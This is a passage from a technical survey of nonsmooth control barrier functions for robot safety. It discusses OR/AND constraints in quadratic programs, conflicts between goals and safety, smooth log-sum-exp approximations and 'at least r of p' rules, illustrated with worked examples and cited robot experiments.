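The test used a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot with a laser scanner, and all the computation ran on board. The robot had to visit four waypoints in order. The task controller drove it towards each one but ignored obstacles, and on its own would have hit several of them. A scan arrived every 200 milliseconds and the algorithm took about 10 milliseconds to process it, so with encoder updates between scans it could have run at about 100 Hz. The settings were d = 0.2 metres, ε = 0.2 and α(h) = 100h³. Near h = 0, the margin ε includes every measured point within about half a metre.

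The robot visited all four waypoints without a collision. At the lowest value of h, 0.000636, the distance from the protected point to the nearest measured point exceeded the required 0.2 metres by less than 2 millimetres. The value of h stayed positive across the scans, so the assumption about jumps held in this run.

That assumption is easier to satisfy when obstacles stand still, because the scanner usually detects them from a distance. The algorithm treats the measured points as fixed until the next scan. In 200 milliseconds, a person walking at 1 metre per second covers 0.2 metres, which is the entire required distance. The theorem allows functions that change between scans, so a controller could include predicted motion, but the one in the TurtleBot3 test did not.

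Safari and Hoagg (2024), in *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments*, use a smooth alternative to the jumps. Each set of sensor data gives a local barrier function for a region that will remain safe for some time. A smooth approximation of the maximum, which changes gradually over time, blends the most recent of these functions into one that describes roughly the union of the recently measured safe regions. A formula gives the safe input, so no numerical solver is needed. They applied the method to a ground robot with significant inertia and to a quadrotor.

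## Where the method is too cautious or has no solution, and the alternatives

### The price of an OR

At (0, 2), where the point robot is equally far from its two radio stations, the QP imposes both stations' inequalities. A desired velocity of (1, 0) would take the robot closer to station B, whose function would rise at rate 4, so the robot wouldn't lose contact. But station A's function would fall at rate 4, and its inequality, −4u₁ − 4u₂ ≥ −1, lets it fall at a rate of at most 1. The QP therefore returns (0.625, −0.375), which slows the robot and bends its path down towards the obstacle.

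This detour is short. The two station functions differ by 8|x₁|, so the QP no longer includes station A's inequality once |x₁| exceeds ε/8, or about 0.006 units of sideways motion when ε = 0.05.

The extra inequality rules out an unlikely motion. Suppose a controller commands (−1, 0.5) to the left of the line x₁ = 0 and (1, 0.5) to the right of it. On each side the robot approaches the nearer station. On the line itself, Filippov's construction also allows the average, (0, 0.5), and a robot that follows it from (0, 2) leaves the range of both stations after about 0.47 time units. Any small push to the left or right would end this motion. But the 2017 theorem guarantees safety for every Filippov solution, so a controller that meets its conditions must exclude this one too.

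The method's caution matters more when a rule has a deadline. In *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions*, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2022) study rules such as "reach region A or region B within five seconds". They argue that requiring one input to raise several tied functions at once is too conservative.

For example, suppose the stations are moved to (−4, 0) and (4, 0), the obstacle is removed, and the robot starts at the origin. Both station functions equal −7, so the robot is out of range. It has five seconds to get within range of either station. A suitable barrier function is the maximum of the two functions, plus 8 − 1.6t. It starts at 1, and keeping it nonnegative ensures that the robot is in range at t = 5. With α(h) = h, the barrier function can initially fall at a rate of at most 1. Since the added term falls at rate 1.6, the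 maximum must rise at a rate of at least 0.6. Imposing this on both station functions gives −8u₁ ≥ 0.6 and 8u₁ ≥ 0.6, which no velocity satisfies, although the robot could drive to either station.

Wiltz and Dimarogonas solve a separate optimisation problem for each tied function and apply the solution with the lowest objective value. The problem for station B includes B's inequality and requires B's function to stay at least as high as A's. Its smallest solution is (0.075, 0). The problem for station A gives (−0.075, 0), which has the same objective value, so the controller may use either. This approach also solves the original example at (0, 2), where the problem for station B leaves the desired velocity (1, 0) unchanged.

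They tested the method in a 60-second simulation of three robots. One rule required at least one pair of robots to come close together between the 10th and 20th seconds. Another required robot 2 or robot 3 to stay near its assigned point for the last ten seconds. The combined function never fell below zero, and computing an input took 16 milliseconds on average, fast enough for 50 updates a second.

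Their guarantee is weaker in that it covers only motions whose velocity matches the controller's command at almost every moment, not every Filippov solution. This matters little for an OR, because the missing motions balance on a line, but it matters more at the corner of an AND. The method also adds its extra condition only at exact ties, and a robot that updates at intervals almost never lands on one. In the V-shaped example with a steady downward drift, such a robot would apply one inequality at a time, zigzag across the line and leave the safe set. Kamaldar's selection rule, which takes only one component from each OR, avoids both problems.

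### Goals that conflict with safety

Fixed safety rules alone can't conflict if the robot can stand still. Inside the safe set, −α(h) is never positive, so zero velocity satisfies every inequality. Standing still no longer satisfies every constraint once goals are added, because their constraints require motion.

The following is a constructed case that uses the formulas and settings of the farming experiment. Two patches lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Robot 1 is at (0, 0.1) and robot 2 at (0, −0.1), and either robot may take either patch. The two assignments tie with V = 1.01, so the QP requires each robot to approach both patches at once. If robot 1 has velocity (a, b), its constraints are

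2a + 0.2b ≤ −0.3 and −2a + 0.2b ≤ −0.3.

Adding them gives b ≤ −1.5, so robot 1 must move down at a speed of at least 1.5. By symmetry, robot 2 must move up at least as fast, so the gap between them must close at a rate of at least 3. But the collision function is 0.2² − 0.15² = 0.0175, and its constraint lets the gap close at a rate of only about 0.13, so the QP has no solution.

Choosing one assignment would remove the conflict. Robot 1 could then drive left and robot 2 right, each at a speed of 0.15, without coming closer together. The conflict also disappears once the robots have moved 0.0125 in these opposite directions, because the values of the two assignments then differ by more than ε = 0.05.

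*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) gives an exact test for conflicts among barrier constraints when inputs are unlimited. The QP has no solution if and only if the inequalities can be multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added so that the inputs cancel and a false statement remains. The same test works for goal constraints, which are also linear. In the two-patch case, let w be robot 1's vertical velocity minus robot 2's. The four goal constraints add up to 0.4w ≤ −1.2, while the collision constraint is 0.4w ≥ −0.054, so no w satisfies both. The test is easy to run at one state, but guaranteeing that the QP always has a solution requires ruling out conflicts at every state the robots might reach.

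Glotfelter and colleagues suggest adding slack variables to the goal constraints. Each constraint becomes

∇V_i(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −min(c, V(x)) + δ_i,

and the cost includes a penalty on δ_i, so that the QP gives up progress only when it has to. The safety constraints stay strict. As the team notes, the price is that the robots may no longer achieve the goal.

In the two-patch case, for example, if all four slack variables carry the same quadratic penalty, the QP has a single solution that is symmetric between left and right, so neither robot moves sideways. The robots creep towards each other, slow down as the gap approaches 0.15, and reach neither patch. They remain safe, but they can't finish until a disturbance breaks the symmetry.

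### Input limits and disturbances

Motors limit how fast a robot can move. The cap c = 0.3 was meant to respect this limit, but it can fail when there is a tie. In the two-patch case, each robot would need to move at 1.5 metres per second, several times its maximum speed. A robot exactly on the line between the patches could not approach both at any speed.

Input limits can also make safety rules incompatible when a robot can't stop immediately. The barrier function then has to account for braking distance, as the 2016 collision function does, and some allowed input must still satisfy all the constraints together.

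Disturbances fit into the existing theory because the 2017 theorem allows a set of possible velocities at each state. The engineer can enlarge that set to include every velocity a disturbance might produce. Suppose wheel slip can add a velocity of up to 0.1 in any direction to the point robot's motion. At (2, 0) the obstacle function has gradient (4, 0), so the worst disturbance lowers its rate of change by 0.4. The barrier condition becomes 4u₁ − 0.4 ≥ −3, and the fastest permitted approach drops from 0.75 to 0.65. At the edge of the obstacle, the robot has to command a retreat at 0.1 to stay in place under the worst disturbance.

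Glotfelter and colleagues left disturbances out of their 2020 controller but cited Emam and colleagues' work on the Robotarium as covering similar scenarios. Robustness to disturbances makes conflicts between constraints more likely, because standing still is not always enough and a robot in a narrow gap between two obstacles may have to retreat from both at once.

A larger ε can also help against disturbances, but the extra constraints make it harder to guarantee that the QP has a solution, as *A Control Barrier Function Composition Approach for Multi-Agent Systems in Marine Applications* notes.

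### Replacing the corners with smooth curves

Molnar and Ames avoid corners altogether. For an OR of N functions, they replace the maximum with

h = (1/κ) ln(e^(κh₁) + … + e^(κh_N)),

where a larger κ gives a closer approximation. The largest h_i dominates the sum, and the result exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(N)/κ. An engineer can subtract ln(N)/κ to make sure that the new safe set lies inside the original one. For an AND, the formula is −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_N)), which never exceeds the true minimum.

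The gradient of the smooth function is a weighted average of the component gradients. At (0, 2) the two stations have equal weight, so their gradients (−4, −4) and (4, −4) average to (0, −4). The obstacle has almost no influence here if κ is 10 or more. With the correction for the OR, h is still 1 and the barrier condition is u₂ ≤ 0.25. The desired velocity (1, 0) is now left unchanged, while (0, 1), which leads out of range, is still reduced to (0, 0.25).

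A single constraint also has an explicit solution, so the controller needs no numerical solver. The controller's output can be continuous, which strains motors less than sudden jumps do.

Accuracy is harder to achieve when a rule combines many functions and the robots work close together. In the eight-robot experiment, the minimum of 44 functions fell to about 0.004. κ would have to be about 950 for the worst-case error, ln(44)/κ, to be that small. The actual error is smaller when only a few functions are close to the minimum. Molnar and Ames warn that exponentials can cause numerical problems when κ is large, and they suggest rescaling the component functions.

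Wiltz and Dimarogonas raise a different objection, that the gradient of a smooth approximation can vanish. In the deadline example, the stations' gradients at the origin are (−8, 0) and (8, 0), so the approximation's gradient, which is their average, is zero. The robot has to raise h, but to first order no velocity changes it, so the constraint has no solution. The problem is milder for a permanent rule without drift, because if the gradient vanishes at a safe point, the constraint becomes 0 ≥ −α(h), which every velocity satisfies.

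Glotfelter and colleagues prefer the minimum and maximum because the controller needs derivatives, and smooth versions are much harder to differentiate. Molnar and Ames's method for nested rules largely removes this difficulty. It computes e^(κh_i) for each component. For an OR it adds these numbers, and for an AND it takes the reciprocal of the sum of their reciprocals. One logarithm at the end gives h, and the chain rule, applied in the same order, gives its derivative.

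The OR is a sum, as in Wang and colleagues' 2016 method, but the component functions aren't cut off at zero, so the smooth function can guide a robot back from an unsafe state. Molnar and Ames simulated a robot that had to stay on a network of straight and circular roads. When it started outside the roads, it returned to them and stayed there. Their formula doesn't ensure that a suitable input exists at every state, so an engineer still has to check that the result is a valid barrier function.

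*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (Ahmad and Leahy, 2026) compared a smooth minimum with a QP that imposed every safety rule separately, in 3,000 random simulations of a wheeled robot with two to five rules and two to six successive waypoints. With five rules and six waypoints, the separate constraints kept the robot safe in only 58% of runs. They failed when the QP had no solution and the controller used the unfiltered command instead. The smooth minimum kept the robot safe in every run.

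The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. Unlike the separate constraints, the smooth version had an extra safety margin, about 0.08 for five rules, which helped compensate for the robot's motion between updates. A different fallback, such as stopping, might also have prevented some of the failures. The test covered only rules joined by AND, and the QP included all of them, whereas the almost-active set would have left out any whose values were far from the minimum.

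Enwerem and Baras (2023), in *Safe Collective Control under Noisy Inputs and Competing Constraints*, smooth the corner with a polynomial and require the barrier condition to hold with high probability under random disturbances. The resulting inputs were more conservative than those from the log-sum-exp formula.

### Rules of the form "at least r of p"

Some rules need a count rather than a single AND or OR. A team might have to keep at least four of its 11 robots in an area, no matter which four. In *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025) handle such rules by taking the r-th largest value of the p component functions as h. If h is at least zero, then at least r of the components are too. An AND is the case r = p, and an OR is the case r = 1.

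The controller keeps one constraint for every component k:

dh_k/dt ≥ −α(h + |h_k − h|).

If h_k is above h, the right side is −α(h_k), the usual barrier condition. If h_k is below h, the right side is −α(2h − h_k), so the constraint loosens as h_k falls. A robot at station B can therefore move away from station A. At (2, 0), for example, the station functions are −7 and 9. With α(h) = h, A's constraint is −8u₁ ≥ −25, so the robot can drive away from A at any speed up to 3.125.

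The constraints loosen gradually instead of dropping out of the QP, which makes the controller continuous without changing the safe set. It also makes the controller more cautious near a tie. At (0, 2) the two station constraints are the same as in the original method, so the velocity (1, 0) again becomes (0.625, −0.375). Along the line x₂ = 2, station A's constraint keeps altering the command (1, 0) until x₁ reaches about 0.31, whereas the almost-active set with ε = 0.05 drops the constraint at about x₁ = 0.006.

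Ong and colleagues simulated 11 robots patrolling two separate L-shaped areas, each of which had to contain at least four robots at all times. Describing whether one robot is in one area takes six component functions, so the QP has 6 × 2 × 11 = 132 constraints. The robots met this requirement throughout the simulation and could leave an area when enough others remained.

The paper compares the 132 constraints with 5,448 Boolean combinations, but the 5,448 include redundant ones, such as combinations of five robots when four are enough. Listing only the groups of four takes 330 combinations per area, or 660 in total, still far more than 132. The 2020 theory could also handle the r-th largest value without such a list, because this value is continuous and always equals one of the components. However, Glotfelter and colleagues' algorithm has no counting operator.

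The method still requires the QP to have a solution, which is harder to prove than for an AND because the constraints also apply to components that are already negative. Ong and colleagues leave a full answer to future work, but they expect fewer difficulties in tasks like the patrol, where each component depends on only one robot's velocity.

### Ships and communication networks

Other groups have used nonsmooth barrier functions for rules that are hard to write as simple distances. The marine study simulated a leader, nine followers and two obstacles. At least one follower had to keep the leader within range and inside its sensor's field of view, with nothing blocking the line of sight. The rule joins these three requirements with AND for each follower, then joins the nine followers with OR. Further ANDs add collision avoidance and limits on the vehicles' orientations.

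The distance from a line of sight to another vehicle is the result of an optimisation problem and has no explicit derivative, so the QP uses a lower bound on how fast this distance changes. Because all the rules are combined, the engineer has to choose only one rate function, rather than one for each rule, all of which would have to work together. The study's safety proof assumes that the QP always has a solution. The tests also included a real team of one surface vessel and two underwater vehicles.

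*Nonsmooth Control Barrier Function Design of Continuous Constraints for Network Connectivity Maintenance* (Ong, Capelli and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to a function that has corners without any Boolean operators. The function is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of link strengths. It measures how well a robot network is connected and is zero when the network splits. It can have a corner where it equals the next eigenvalue, so the team designed constraints that keep the controller continuous there, to avoid rapid switching. In simulations and an experiment with four small wheeled robots, no robot could simply drive to its target without risking the network's connection. The robots completed their tasks, and the network stayed connected throughout.
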